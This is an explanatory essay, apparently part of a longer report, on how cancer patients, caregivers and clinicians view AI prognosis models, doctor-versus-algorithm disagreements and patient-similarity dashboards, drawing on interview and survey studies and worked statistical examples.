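Wide use is poor evidence that a tool works, though it is reasonable to prefer one that has been tested for longer. One patient assumed that doctors wouldn't use something unless they thought it worked well, but Watson for Oncology had spread widely without proof that it helped patients. Another patient said they would ask for the model's success rate, which is a better test if the answer includes what counts as a success.

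### Hope and the wish for a straight answer

Seven caregivers and five patients worried that a prediction could take away a patient's hope, but only one surgeon did. A caregiver imagined his wife expecting to live two years and then hearing that she had one. He said that she might stop fighting and that the prediction might be wrong. One patient feared that others would trust the model too much, become depressed and give up on treatment that could help them.

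The surgeon who shared this concern thought that part of the job was to offer hope to people who had read online that there was none. An algorithm could make the outcome seem fixed when it was not. Another patient was more cheerful about the uncertainty, reasoning that some people do better than predicted, so a prediction that might be wrong always leaves room for hope. Parsons and colleagues point out that this view could help patients continue with treatment, but could also lead them to neglect the reality of their situation.

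One patient wanted the model because a computer has no feelings and, she thought, would tell her the truth directly. When she learned of her diagnosis, she thought of her children and begged the doctors to save her life. Afterwards, she worried that they would be less straightforward with her because she had been so upset. One caregiver also expected the model to be unbiased, but another found prediction cold.

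Her suspicion was reasonable. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* cites research showing that physicians often overestimate survival, or are reluctant to discuss it because they think the patient is distressed. Walsh, Polacek and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with glioblastoma*, note that glioblastoma patients tend to have unrealistic views of their prognosis, and that communication may be part of the reason. Some patients probably decide on surgery and chemotherapy expecting to live much longer than their doctors think they will.

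But the model would not necessarily have given her what she wanted, because a surgeon who softens his own estimates can also soften the model's prediction when he passes it on. She would need to see the output herself. Three surgeons worried that this would confuse patients and families, particularly if the results appeared in an online portal with nobody there to explain them. Showing the prediction to patients who ask for it, with the surgeon in the room, would partly address both concerns.

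The form of the prediction may also matter. Some patients in the study by Hildebrand and colleagues reacted badly to seeing a median survival figure. A median of 14 months means that half of similar patients live longer than that, but patients can easily mistake it for a prediction of when they will die. The three broad groups in the St. Louis model make this mistake less likely, although a prediction of "less than a year" is still harsh.

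None of the people interviewed had received a prediction from the model, so the interviews show only what they hoped or feared one would do. Nobody followed patients who were given a prediction to see whether they became more depressed, stopped treatment early or planned their remaining time better. For now, the most practical advice from Parsons and colleagues is that surgeons should ask patients what they want to know instead of assuming.

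That advice may not suit everyone. *Analyzing Cultural Preferences to Improve Patient Satisfaction in Neuro-oncologic Care* describes a survey of 24 glioblastoma patients at one institution. White patients favoured an approach to disclosing a terminal diagnosis that centred on the patient's autonomy, while Hispanic patients preferred one centred on the family. The survey was very small, but the St. Louis interviews could not have found this difference because none of their patients or caregivers identified as Hispanic. Some patients may want the surgeon to speak to their family before deciding how much to tell them.

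### Deciding whether and how to operate

In the second half of the study, the interviewers asked about using the model to make surgical decisions. Patients were the most positive. Ten of the 13 named a benefit, compared with 8 of the 14 caregivers and 7 of the 15 surgeons.

| Number who raised each point about surgery | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the surgeon decide | 8 | 6 | 3 |
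| Helps the patient decide | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Helps surgeons, patients and families talk | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Is still experimental | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Surgeon may rely on it too much | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| May be inaccurate or not apply to the patient | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The groups no longer differ on over-reliance, which is another reason not to make too much of that difference in the prognosis answers. Participants also raised fewer points overall. Parsons and colleagues suggest that they may not have wanted to repeat what they had said about prognosis, since those questions came first. That would explain why no patient mentioned accuracy here when at least six had done so earlier.

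Surgeons were much less likely than patients to think the model would help them decide. Two said that neurosurgeons already trust their own experience and existing guidelines, and might ignore the model's output. Another saw nothing new in the model, since an MRI scan is also a computer-generated image. That comparison is imperfect because a surgeon can check a scan against what they find during the operation, but can't check a two-year survival prediction then.

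One surgeon did want more numbers. He said families ask about the risks of surgery, but published papers all give different figures. He would have liked to tell them the likely range of survival after an operation and the chance of losing a particular function, and then let them choose. These figures would help patients decide how much risk to accept, but the survival model that Luckett and colleagues published in 2023 can't provide them because it doesn't predict the results of different treatments.

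Almost everyone who wanted the model wanted it alongside a surgeon's judgement. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* offers some evidence that this combination can work, at least for a narrower question. It describes a model, developed and tested with 811 patients, that predicts how much of a tumour the surgeon will be able to remove, which does not settle whether the patient should have the operation. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 53% for human experts and 94% for experts and model together. That improvement is surprisingly large given that the model was only moderately good on its own.

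The St. Louis interviewers also asked what should happen when the surgeon disagrees with the model. Parsons and colleagues have saved those answers for later papers, but some participants touched on the problem anyway.

One surgeon described a young man with a glioblastoma deep in the left side of his brain. Most hospitals would not have operated, and the tumour had the genetic markers of a poor prognosis. But the man wanted to live and the surgeon thought he could remove the tumour, so he did. The patient lived for more than two years. The surgeon guessed that an algorithm would have predicted three to eight months and ruled out surgery, and he worried that such predictions could become self-fulfilling.

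A model might predict that a patient will die soon, and the surgeon might therefore decide not to operate. Without the operation, the patient does die soon, and the prediction looks correct. If developers then add the case to the training data, the next version becomes more likely to predict an early death for similar patients. Nobody finds out which of them would have done well with surgery, because surgeons have stopped operating on them.

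The young man's case is weaker evidence that the model would have been wrong about him. He might have lived as long without surgery, and surgeons are more likely to remember a patient who did unexpectedly well than one who died when expected. The 2023 survival model used age but not genetic markers, so its prediction for a young man might have been better than the surgeon assumed.

Another surgeon would have had less trouble accepting a bleak prediction. A poor prognosis that counted against surgery would match his existing view, since an operation can use up the good time a patient has left. He would want to understand the reasons for any disagreement, particularly if the model favoured a more aggressive operation, because that carries more risk.

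His caution makes sense, but it would lead him to examine advice to operate more closely than advice not to. Mistaken advice against surgery, which can be self-fulfilling, would then be harder to catch, because the surgeon would agree with the model and have no reason to override it. Patients couldn't correct this mistake by refusing treatment, so those who still wanted the operation would have to find another surgeon. Some patients thought the model's information could help them decide whether to go to a different hospital for the surgery they preferred.

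One patient suggested that, in the conversation before surgery, the surgeon could say what he thought before using the AI, what he thought afterwards, and how serious the risks were. If the AI had changed the surgeon's mind, the patient could then ask why.

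## Surveys: whose judgement should prevail when doctor and algorithm disagree

The glioblastoma researchers have not yet published what their participants said about disagreements between surgeon and model. Other researchers have surveyed larger groups, usually with a question of a sentence or two, and most people who pick a side choose the doctor. But the size of that majority depends a good deal on the wording, and it is smaller when people have to choose between two tests for a spot on their lung than when they are asked whether they agree with a principle.

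### The question asked directly

McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022) asked this question most directly, in *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*. In October 2019 they surveyed 844 of the 918 new medical students at two Munich universities. The students, whose median age was 19, had to suppose that a physician and a "well-tested and accurate AI algorithm" disagreed about a treatment decision, and then rate three statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Of those who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should be followed, 8.4% that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% that the patient should choose between them.

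The percentages add up to more than 100 because students rated each statement separately. At least 94 of them must have agreed both that the physician's judgement should be followed and that the patient should choose. They may have thought that the physician's view should count for more than the algorithm's, but that the patient could still accept or reject the advice. Students disagreed most about patient choice, with the middle half of their answers covering five points of the scale, compared with two for each of the other statements.

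The respondents had just enrolled to become physicians, and nearly two-thirds of them did not feel well informed about AI in medicine. Some of their other answers suggest why they favoured the physician. 85.9% agreed that AI could not advise in unforeseen situations because it lacked information, and 78.5% that it was not flexible enough for every patient. They were also more worried about AI undermining the autonomy of physicians (80.1%) than that of patients (60.7%), perhaps because they planned to be physicians themselves.

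In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) put a similar question to 229 patients waiting for scans at a Cologne hospital in early 2020, 144 of whom had previously been diagnosed with cancer. Asked about a disagreement over treatment, 146 of the 154 patients who picked a side (94.8%) chose the physician over the AI. The other 75 patients, about a third of the sample, had no opinion or left the question blank. Of the full sample, about 64% chose the physician and 3.5% the AI. Lennartz and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of Chinese cancer patients in which 91.3% would have followed the physician on treatment.

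The questionnaire offered the Cologne patients only three answers, which were the physician, the AI or no opinion. Some patients who chose no opinion may have wanted to answer that they would rather decide for themselves.

Their other ratings help explain the preference. On a five-point scale, they had more confidence in AI than in physicians to plan treatment according to the latest science (3.96 against 3.71), but much more confidence in physicians to propose the appropriate treatment (4.08 against 3.30). They seem to have distinguished between knowing the research and knowing what suits a particular person, which is a sensible reason to want a physician to decide. It is also a reason for the physician to look into a disagreement, since the software's recommendation may be based on a trial that the physician has missed.

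### When the algorithm is more accurate, or more worried

The description "well-tested and accurate" doesn't specify whether the algorithm is more accurate than the physician. *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics*, a German survey from 2020, included a comparison of their accuracy in its questions about suspicious moles. If the two were equally accurate, 89% of respondents would agree to a biopsy or removal that only the physician recommended, and 85% to one that only the algorithm recommended. If the algorithm was proven to be more accurate, the figures were 80% for the physician and 91% for the algorithm. Accuracy made a difference, but in every case most respondents would agree to the procedure.

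Patients in a Dutch survey about prostate scans were more cautious. According to *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists, but only 15% would let it decide alone, even if it was highly certain.

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults about a specific case rather than a general principle. Participants imagined that a lung-cancer screening scan had found a small nodule. They were given two readings of the scan, one with a 1–2% risk of cancer and advice to have another scan in six months, and the other with a 5–15% risk and advice to have further imaging immediately. The researchers randomly varied which reading came from the radiologist and which from the AI, and participants chose what to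 do. The paper reports how many followed the radiologist, and the share who chose immediate imaging can be calculated from those figures.

| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Chose immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | None | 37.0% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 36.7% |
| Wait six months | Immediate imaging | 52.1% |
| Immediate imaging | Wait six months | 64.5% |

When only the AI gave a warning, just over half of the participants rejected the radiologist's advice to wait. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which nearly everyone who picks a side would follow the doctor. Still, a warning from the radiologist alone persuaded more people than a warning from the AI alone. Many participants were also inclined towards more testing from the start, and over a third wanted immediate imaging even when neither the radiologist nor the AI had recommended it.

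Participants gave a lower rating to the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI did (6.82 out of 10, against about 7.5 in the other groups), but they did not penalise the one who advised more. People who generally want everything possible done disagreed especially strongly with the advice to wait, while those who prefer to avoid intervention disliked the radiologist who advised more testing than the AI did. To some extent, people were choosing the advice they liked rather than judging who gave it.

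The scan was hypothetical, and agreeing to another scan is much easier than agreeing to chemotherapy. But if patients react the same way to treatment advice, physicians will find it harder to override software that recommends too much treatment than software that recommends too little.

### Comfort with AI in cancer care

Many surveys ask the easier question of whether patients are comfortable with AI at all. In *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 people with a history of cancer between September and December 2024. They recruited participants at clinics affiliated with Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital whose specialists had trained Watson. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were receiving treatment at the time.

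| Use of AI | Patients comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 80.2% |
| Exercise advice | 78.2% |
| Diet advice | 74.8% |
| Advice on herbs and supplements | 72.4% |
| Diagnosis | 70.4% |
| Symptom management | 67.5% |
| Treatment planning | 64.8% |
| Prognosis | 61.5% |

Respondents were least comfortable with AI in treatment planning and prognosis, where a mistake could mean that a patient misses a treatment or receives a harmful one, though nearly two-thirds were comfortable with both. A patient may be comfortable with AI in treatment planning because she expects her oncologist to overrule it when necessary, so this finding doesn't show that patients would accept the software's plan over their oncologist's.

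About half of the patients (49.7%) were at least somewhat concerned about AI in their care, although 80.5% expected it to improve cancer care over the next five years. At least 98 patients must have held both views. The most common fears were losing human interaction with doctors (49.1%) and medical errors (47.9%), followed by breaches of privacy (42.7%), difficulty understanding the technology (40%) and worse discrimination in health care (33.9%). Patients rated a fixed list of five harms, which did not include treatment that ignored their wishes.

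Patients who used AI applications such as ChatGPT at least weekly were less likely to be concerned than those who used them less often (30% against 53.6%). Exposure may reduce concern, as Santos Teles and colleagues suggest, but people who worry less about AI are also more likely to start using it, and only 60 patients were weekly users. Patients with a college degree were more likely to be hopeful than those without one (83.5% against 72.6%), but just as likely to be concerned. Being in treatment made no clear difference to hope or concern.

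The researchers also contrast their results with a 2022 survey in which only 39% of US adults were comfortable with their health care provider relying on AI. They think growing familiarity with AI may explain the difference. The wording could explain part of it, because a doctor who relies on AI sounds less careful than one who uses it for help. The samples also differed greatly. More than three-quarters of the New York patients had a college degree, and research staff had approached them in the clinic, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

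### Complaints about doctors

*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations that a doctor reached alone, with a risk calculator, or with AI. Each of the 1,185 participants, US adults from an online panel, read six medical scenarios in June and July 2024. Two concerned cancer, one about whether to have a lung biopsy and the other about a colonoscopy.

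Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting rather than distrusting a recommendation were 35% higher for a doctor alone than for a doctor with a calculator, and 41% lower for a doctor with AI. Yet in every scenario except depression, participants most often preferred the doctor with a calculator (46% to 54% of choices). No more than about 21% preferred the doctor with AI in any scenario.

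These answers are compatible if people trust doctors but still want them to check their judgement against something. The preference for calculators over AI is less informative, because the researchers told participants that calculators can easily explain their predictions, whereas AI cannot always do so. Other experiments on doctors who use AI have also given mixed results. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) notes that some found patients trusted such doctors about as much as doctors working alone, while others found that disclosing the use of AI made doctors seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

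The survey's most useful evidence on overriding is what participants wrote about doctors. Patients' involvement or individual needs were the main subject of 11% of the responses about doctors, compared with 6% of the responses about AI. Many of these participants wanted to make decisions together with their doctor, while others complained. One wrote that the doctor "does not take my considerations seriously", and another that doctors don't know "what I need or want for my body". Another participant, whose comment the researchers classified under ethics and fairness, feared that doctors cared more about the hospital's interests or their own financial gain than about the patient's health.

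A minority of participants made such complaints, and 40% had no concerns about doctors. But the complaints point to a weakness in the case for following the physician. A physician who has not asked about a patient's wishes has no more information about them than the software has, so an override may replace the software's assumptions with the physician's own.

Grauman, Ancillotti and colleagues (2023), in *Precision cancer medicine and the doctor-patient relationship*, reviewed 35 articles and found that some physicians rejected allocating treatment by a patient's predicted chance of benefit, because they believed that trying was important and that every patient deserved a chance. They also doubted that the models included everything relevant to an individual. Some would avoid ordering a test so that they could continue treatment whatever the result might have been.

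Patients may well want treatment despite a discouraging prediction too. Grauman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients accepted treatment that was unlikely to help because it let them feel they had tried everything. They also found that patients who did not qualify for a targeted drug could feel abandoned. A physician who ignores a discouraging prediction may be giving these patients what they want, at the risk of side effects with little prospect of benefit. But another patient with the same prediction might prefer to spend the time at home, and a physician who believes that everyone deserves a chance may never learn this.

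There is less evidence about how patients react when nobody can explain an algorithm's output. Articles in the review often described unexplainable output as a threat to communication and responsibility, but Grauman and colleagues found no actual example of it from cancer care. Eleven of the 35 articles were theoretical or opinion pieces.

### Who is missing from the surveys

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of 2,114 people with cancer in 15 countries. Nine of the studies examined whether patients preferred care from a physician, AI, or a physician using AI, and most preferred the combination. Their trust in the software often depended on whether their physician endorsed it, as it did for many of the glioblastoma patients. A smaller group would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

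People with advanced cancer are almost absent from this evidence. Only three of the 19 studies reported cancer stage, and just 99 of the 2,114 patients had metastatic disease. Most of the 99 probably came from one of the three, Lee and Lee's Korean satisfaction survey, whose published percentages imply that it included about 78 people with stage 4 cancer. Watson had played no part in treating about 60 of those people. Another of the three was Hildebrand and colleagues' set of 15 interviews about survival predictions.

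This gap is serious because, as Hilbers and colleagues suggest, people with metastatic cancer may fear that a model will recommend less aggressive treatment because of their poor prognosis, regardless of what they want. These patients also have less time than others to recover from a wrong decision, whether the software or the doctor made it.

Young adults are also underrepresented, and their priorities can be quite different. A woman of 25 may care more than a woman of 75 about her fertility or about side effects that last for decades. If software has learned mainly from older patients, the younger woman may have more reason to want an override, but these studies contain little evidence about whether people her age do. The studies also lean towards highly educated patients. Findings on education conflict, with one study finding that older and less educated patients were more likely to trust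 AI's assessments.

Hilbers and colleagues report greater acceptance of AI in Asia than in Europe or North America, but the Asian evidence is too limited to support a comparison between continents. It consists of three studies, including one with a single patient and the Watson satisfaction survey.

Most people who answer these questions have also never knowingly dealt with such a tool. Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewed 18 Norwegian men who knew their hospital had used AI in diagnosing them. Their trust was based on the health system and its staff. For these men at least, experience of AI had not led them to trust the software instead of people, although they had encountered it during diagnosis and not in a dispute about treatment.

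*Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies, many of them on tools that patients or clinicians had tried. Patients generally found the tools easy to understand, and their complaints were more practical than those in opinion surveys. For instance, nine of 21 women who tried a breast-cancer risk tool wanted clearer information with less jargon. Clinicians worried about outdated information and about giving too much or too little treatment. The review counts fairly simple risk calculators as AI, so its findings may not apply to software that recommends a whole treatment plan.

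### What people mean by "the doctor decides"

Outside cancer care, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed kidney-transplant patients at a German centre that was testing software to predict a patient's risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days (*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*). They conducted 36 interviews, 21 of which included a spouse or other support person. In 30 interviews, participants trusted the physician more than the software for final treatment decisions. Views in the other six were mixed, and nobody trusted the software more.

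Those 30 would probably all have ticked "physician" on a questionnaire, but in conversation they described quite different arrangements. One woman wanted the doctor to be in charge of her treatment decision, with the AI in support, which amounts to giving the doctor a veto. A man of 65 imagined the software raising "a red flag", which he expected the doctor to check and discuss with him rather than simply dismiss.

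Others wanted to discuss the decision and have a say in it. A 57-year-old man hoped to review the results with his doctor and his partner and help decide. A 38-year-old woman wanted the final decision to be "ours", meaning the patient's, the support person's and the physician's. In 22 of the 36 interviews, participants wanted the software to be part of shared decision-making. At least 16 of these participants must have been among the 30 who trusted the physician more.

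Suppose software recommends chemotherapy after a man's bowel operation, but his oncologist thinks he is too frail for it. If she has a veto, she can leave the recommendation out of the conversation. If her job is to check the software, she has to find out why it recommended chemotherapy, and may discover that his record overstates his fitness or that she has underestimated it. If they are to decide together, he hears about the recommendation and her doubts, and can tell her how much risk he would take for a better chance of cure. All three approaches could end without chemotherapy, but he knows there was a choice only if they decide together.

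Transplant patients may find it easier than cancer patients to leave a decision with a physician. Nearly three-quarters of those interviewed had received their kidney more than ten years earlier and were in long-term follow-up, whereas someone with a new cancer diagnosis may have to decide about treatment with an oncologist they have just met. Some of the transplant patients still felt left out of decisions. One woman said she would want to be asked whether she understood and agreed with a recommendation, but she did not expect anyone to ask.

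Hassan and colleagues describe a decision aid for prostate cancer in which the patient enters his preferences and values before the appointment and the clinician receives a printout to use in the consultation. The clinician then knows what the patient cares about before deciding whether to follow any other tool's advice.

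## Dashboards of similar patients: what happens to those with few matches

A dashboard of similar patients starts with the treatments other people had and how they fared, rather than with what the patient wants, as the prostate-cancer decision aid does. It recommends nothing, so it seems to leave physician and patient free to choose, but it is much more useful to someone with a common cancer and no other illness than to someone with a rare combination of problems.

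### What people in New Zealand thought of the idea

Czuba, Apaapa-Timu and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Similarity Analysis and Decision Support Dashboards in Cancer Care*, made mock-ups of these dashboards and interviewed 31 people in New Zealand about them. Nineteen were patients with breast or prostate cancer, seven were clinicians and five had other roles in cancer care. The interviews covered people's attitudes to the dashboards, how well the dashboards fitted their values and goals, and the benefits and burdens they expected.

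Participants generally found the mock-ups acceptable, and most considered the information relevant. Knowing what patients like them had decided made them feel confident making their own decisions. They also liked having the information in one place, including on non-standard treatments, and being able to share it with their whānau (Māori for extended family). Patients and clinicians both had trouble with the word "similar", because an unclear definition would make the results less meaningful and less reliable.

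The confidence may be misplaced. If 80 of 100 similar women chose to have a breast removed, a new patient learns that the choice was common, but not why those women made it. Some may have simply followed their surgeon's advice, and others may have had priorities she does not share.

A companion paper, *Patients and clinicians views on shared decision making in cancer care* (2023), describes what those priorities can be. Its interviews took place between June and September 2022 with the same numbers of patients, clinicians and others, so the participants were probably the same people. Many of them put getting rid of the cancer first. Some with more advanced disease cared most about their quality of life and independence. Side effects such as incontinence and erectile dysfunction put some people off treatment, while others accepted them in order to be treated.

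Losing a breast to mastectomy troubled one woman less than it might have, because her children were past the age of breastfeeding. But the operation affected her sexuality and self-image, and she wondered afterwards whether a more conservative treatment would have suited her better. A search by age, tumour and stage would have found women with the same disease. A chart of their survival would not have answered her question, but a record of how they felt about the operation a year later might have.

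The study did not cover what physicians should do when they disagree with the dashboard. Strictly speaking, there is no recommendation to override. The nearest equivalent is advising a treatment that similar patients rarely had or did worse with. This can go unnoticed if only the physician sees the screen, which is a good argument for also showing it to the patient, who can then ask for the reason.

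These participants were also people for whom a dashboard would probably work well. The team chose breast and prostate cancer partly because they are among the most common cancers in New Zealand, so most of the patients could expect plenty of matches. The team recruited them through cancer support organisations. Six of the 12 clinicians and others also had cancer at the time. The first round of recruitment produced only one Māori participant, and the team then sought out and interviewed five more Māori patients.

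People with a worse prognosis may be less enthusiastic. *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data for Women* describes how women with metastatic breast cancer reacted to charts of other patients' outcomes on a drug. Many thought the figures useful, but many also feared that they would take away hope or discourage women from starting treatment. Some worried about seeing the average time the drug held the disease back without a clear account of how much that time varied.

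### How software decides who is similar

The developer first chooses which features to compare, such as age, stage, mutations and other illnesses. The software then turns the differences between two patients into a distance. One common measure, the Gower distance, scores the difference on each feature from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible) and takes the average. The invented example below uses four features and a database whose oldest and youngest patients are 50 years apart.

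| Feature | New patient | Past patient A | Difference | Past patient B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 60 | 0 | 35 | 0.5 |
| Stage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Rare mutation | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Kidney disease | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Distance | | | 0.5 | | 0.375 |

By this measure B is the closer match, although B is 25 years younger and has a more advanced cancer. Matching this way may be reasonable if the physician wants to know whether a drug is safe for someone with kidney disease, but it is a poor basis for estimating survival at stage 3. Giving stage more weight would reverse the order, so whoever sets the weights strongly influences which patients appear on the screen.

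Specialists do not all agree on what makes patients similar. At a workshop in Halle in March 2025, 17 clinicians, bioinformaticians and data scientists from 13 German institutions each picked the five patients most similar to a given case from 20 invented profiles. Manuilova, Weise and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches in *Findings from the PM4Onco Workshop on Determining Patient Similarity Search Strategies*. One was to look for exactly the same mutation. Another was to prioritise previous treatments, disease stage and the drugs the tumours had become resistant to. The third was to combine many kinds of genetic change with other illnesses in a single calculation.

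These approaches can match the same person with different patients. A woman whose lung cancer has returned after surgery may share a mutation with someone whose tumour has just been removed, but her treatment options are now closer to those of a patient whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Because similarity changes over the course of an illness, a match from her first consultation may no longer be useful at a later one.

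The 2020 workshop report *Recommendations for patient similarity classes* distinguishes similarity in patients' features, outcomes and exposures, plus a mixed class. In *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, Manuilova, Bossenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies and still found no consensus on how to determine patient similarity. About two-thirds of the studies used data on gene activity, and fewer than half used clinical data, which would include much of what a physician notices first.

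The Halle group agreed more readily on the order of steps in a search. The software would identify the tumour's mutations, keep those known to matter, and limit the search to the same type of tumour. It would then retrieve past cases and published evidence and grade the strength of the evidence. Clinicians would fit the results to the individual and make the decision. Limiting the search by tumour type matters because the same mutation rarely calls for comparable treatment in lung and breast cancer.

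After measuring the distances, some programs select a fixed number of the nearest patients. In *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, which is not about cancer, the software lists the ten nearest patients and uses the share who had complications as its estimate. In the example shown, four of the ten had done badly over five years. Such a program always finds ten matches, even for someone whom nobody in the database resembles, because it includes more distant patients. The alternative is to accept only patients within a set distance. An unusual person then gets a short list, which makes the lack of close matches visible.

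### The same 50% from 400 patients and from six

Suppose a physician searches by tumour type, stage and age and finds 400 matching patients, 200 of whom were alive after two years. The physician then adds the patient's rare mutation and kidney disease to the search, which leaves only six matches, three of whom were alive after two years. Both searches give a two-year survival rate of 50%.

A 95% interval shows how far the luck of the sample could have moved the figure. When half the matches survived, a standard method (the Wilson interval) puts its ends this many percentage points above and below 50%:

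margin = 98 ÷ √(number of matches + 3.84)

With 400 matches, the interval around a survival estimate of 50% runs from about 45% to 55%. With six, it runs from about 19% to 81%. One more death among the six would have lowered the estimate from 50% to 33%, while one more among the 400 would have lowered it by a quarter of a point.

The larger search gives a precise estimate from 400 patients, but most of them have healthy kidneys and lack the mutation. The six patients in the smaller search are more like this one, though an estimate from so few is very rough. If the mutation makes no difference to survival, the physician should leave it out of the search and use the larger group. If it makes the usual drug useless, the estimate from the 400 is misleading despite the group's size. Six patients are too few to show which is true, so the physician has to rely on biology, trials or experience with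 related cases.

The uncertainty gets worse when the dashboard compares treatments, which is usually what people want from it. Suppose the patients had divided as follows.

| Alive after two years | 400 matches | 6 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Had chemotherapy | 165 of 300 (55%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Did not | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The evidence for chemotherapy in the right-hand column is weaker than it looks. If chemotherapy had made no difference, there would still be a one in five chance that the three survivors were all among the four patients who had it.

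In the larger group, the gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the treatment may still not be the cause. Doctors may have given chemotherapy to the fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Adding more matches does not correct for this. The University of Michigan's *AI-powered “smart patient retrieval” could transform tumor board decision-making* (2026) describes a perspective article in which Joyce Yan-Ran Wang and colleagues likewise caution that the outcomes come from ordinary treatment patterns, not controlled experiments.

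Wang and colleagues still favour such tools, and their case is strongest for unusual patients. A specialist may see only a handful of comparable people with a rare cancer in a career, but software could search the notes, scans and genetic results of a whole hospital network. If ten hospitals each had six matches with the same survival rate, the interval would narrow to about 38% to 62%. The search might also find people with rare mutations whom the narrow entry rules of drug trials would exclude. Wang and colleagues want the search to begin with firm clinical limits, which would prevent a case like B's from appearing as a close match for a patient at stage 3.

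### Missing from the training data

Some patients get poor estimates because the records include few people like them. The 2025 review found that research on patient similarity concentrated on breast, lung and brain cancers, which have plentiful data, and under-represented rare cancers. Methods that work for common cancers may therefore not work for rare ones.

The same gap is harder to see in models that produce a prediction without listing any matches. Imagine a model that is right about 92% of 950 patients with a common tumour and 60% of 50 patients with a rare one. It is right about 904 of the 1,000, so its developers can truthfully report an accuracy of 90%. That figure could lead a patient with the rare tumour to trust the model too much. A hospital can ask for the accuracy in each group, but with only 50 patients, the true accuracy for the rare tumour could plausibly be anywhere from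 46% to 72%.

Adding more people from a neglected group helps only if their records fairly reflect what treatment could do for them, and the New Zealand interviews give reason to doubt that they do. Participants described clinicians not offering treatments to patients who seemed unable to afford them, and one Māori woman recalled feeling disrespected and poorly informed about her options. New Zealand also has a wide gap between publicly funded and privately available cancer treatments.

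Poor care of this kind shows up in a database as poor outcomes. If Māori patients died sooner because doctors had offered them less treatment, a dashboard that matched patients by ethnicity would present that shorter survival as a new Māori patient's prognosis. Leaving ethnicity out would hide the difference and base her prognosis partly on people who had better access to treatment. Showing which treatments the matched patients received would be more useful, because she could then ask whether a treatment they never got would improve her prospects.

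### Labelled a poor responder

A patient who is well represented in the data can also lose out because of what the data show. The breast-cancer drug trastuzumab (Herceptin), which works against tumours that make too much of a protein called HER2, is an early example. Since 2000, doctors in Germany have needed a positive HER2 test before they can use it.

For *Re-focusing the ethical discourse on personalized medicine*, Schleidgen and Marckmann (2013) interviewed 17 people from German research, medicine, industry, insurance, patient groups, regulation and law in 2011. They were struck that nobody mentioned discrimination against patients whom a test identifies as unlikely to respond to a treatment. They give their own example of trastuzumab, for which a test sorts women into "good responders", "non-responders" and "difficult to treat". They argue that women given the less favourable labels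 could have less access to health care and insurance or be at a disadvantage when looking for work.

An obvious reply is that withholding trastuzumab from a woman does not wrong her if it will not work against her tumour, because she avoids the side effects and lost time and can start a more promising treatment. Schleidgen and Marckmann do not dispute that the drug works much better in HER2-positive patients, and they describe discrimination as a potential consequence without documenting a case of it.

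The reply justifies withholding the drug but not the other disadvantages they list, because a negative result is information about only one treatment. A woman may do well on another, and an insurer or employer who takes "non-responder" to describe her general prospects has misunderstood the test.

It also depends on how good the evidence is. Trastuzumab has a known target and has been tested in large trials. A dashboard that labels someone a poor responder because four of six similar patients died has no comparable evidence for that label. Several of the German interviewees similarly worried that dividing patients into ever smaller groups during drug development could mean approving drugs without enough testing for side effects.

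Many predictions also leave some chance that a treatment will work. If a drug shrinks the tumours of 10% of similar patients, "poor responder" describes the group accurately, but one patient may still want the drug and another may consider the odds too low. Withholding it from both protects the second patient but overrules the first. The HER2 test raises this problem less, because a woman whose tumour lacks the drug's target has so little to gain.

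The interviewees were more concerned about money. One researcher had heard that German women aged 35 to 45 got trastuzumab with little difficulty, while those aged 55 to 65 struggled to get it prescribed. This is hearsay, but it describes a different kind of exclusion, because a 60-year-old with a HER2-positive tumour has the right test result and may well benefit from the drug. The argument that refusal protects her therefore does not apply.

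### Refused treatment because of the output

The German HER2 requirement makes treatment conditional on a particular output, whereas a label leaves the decision open, at least in principle. The requirement is fairly safe given the evidence behind it, but applying the same approach to a dashboard would be much riskier.

Suppose a hospital offers an operation only to patients with a predicted two-year survival of at least 40%. The patient with six matches qualifies because three of them survived. If one more had died, perhaps in a road accident, the estimate would be 33% and she would not qualify, even though her own health would be the same. For the patient with 400 matches, the whole interval lies above 40%, so one more death would not change the decision.

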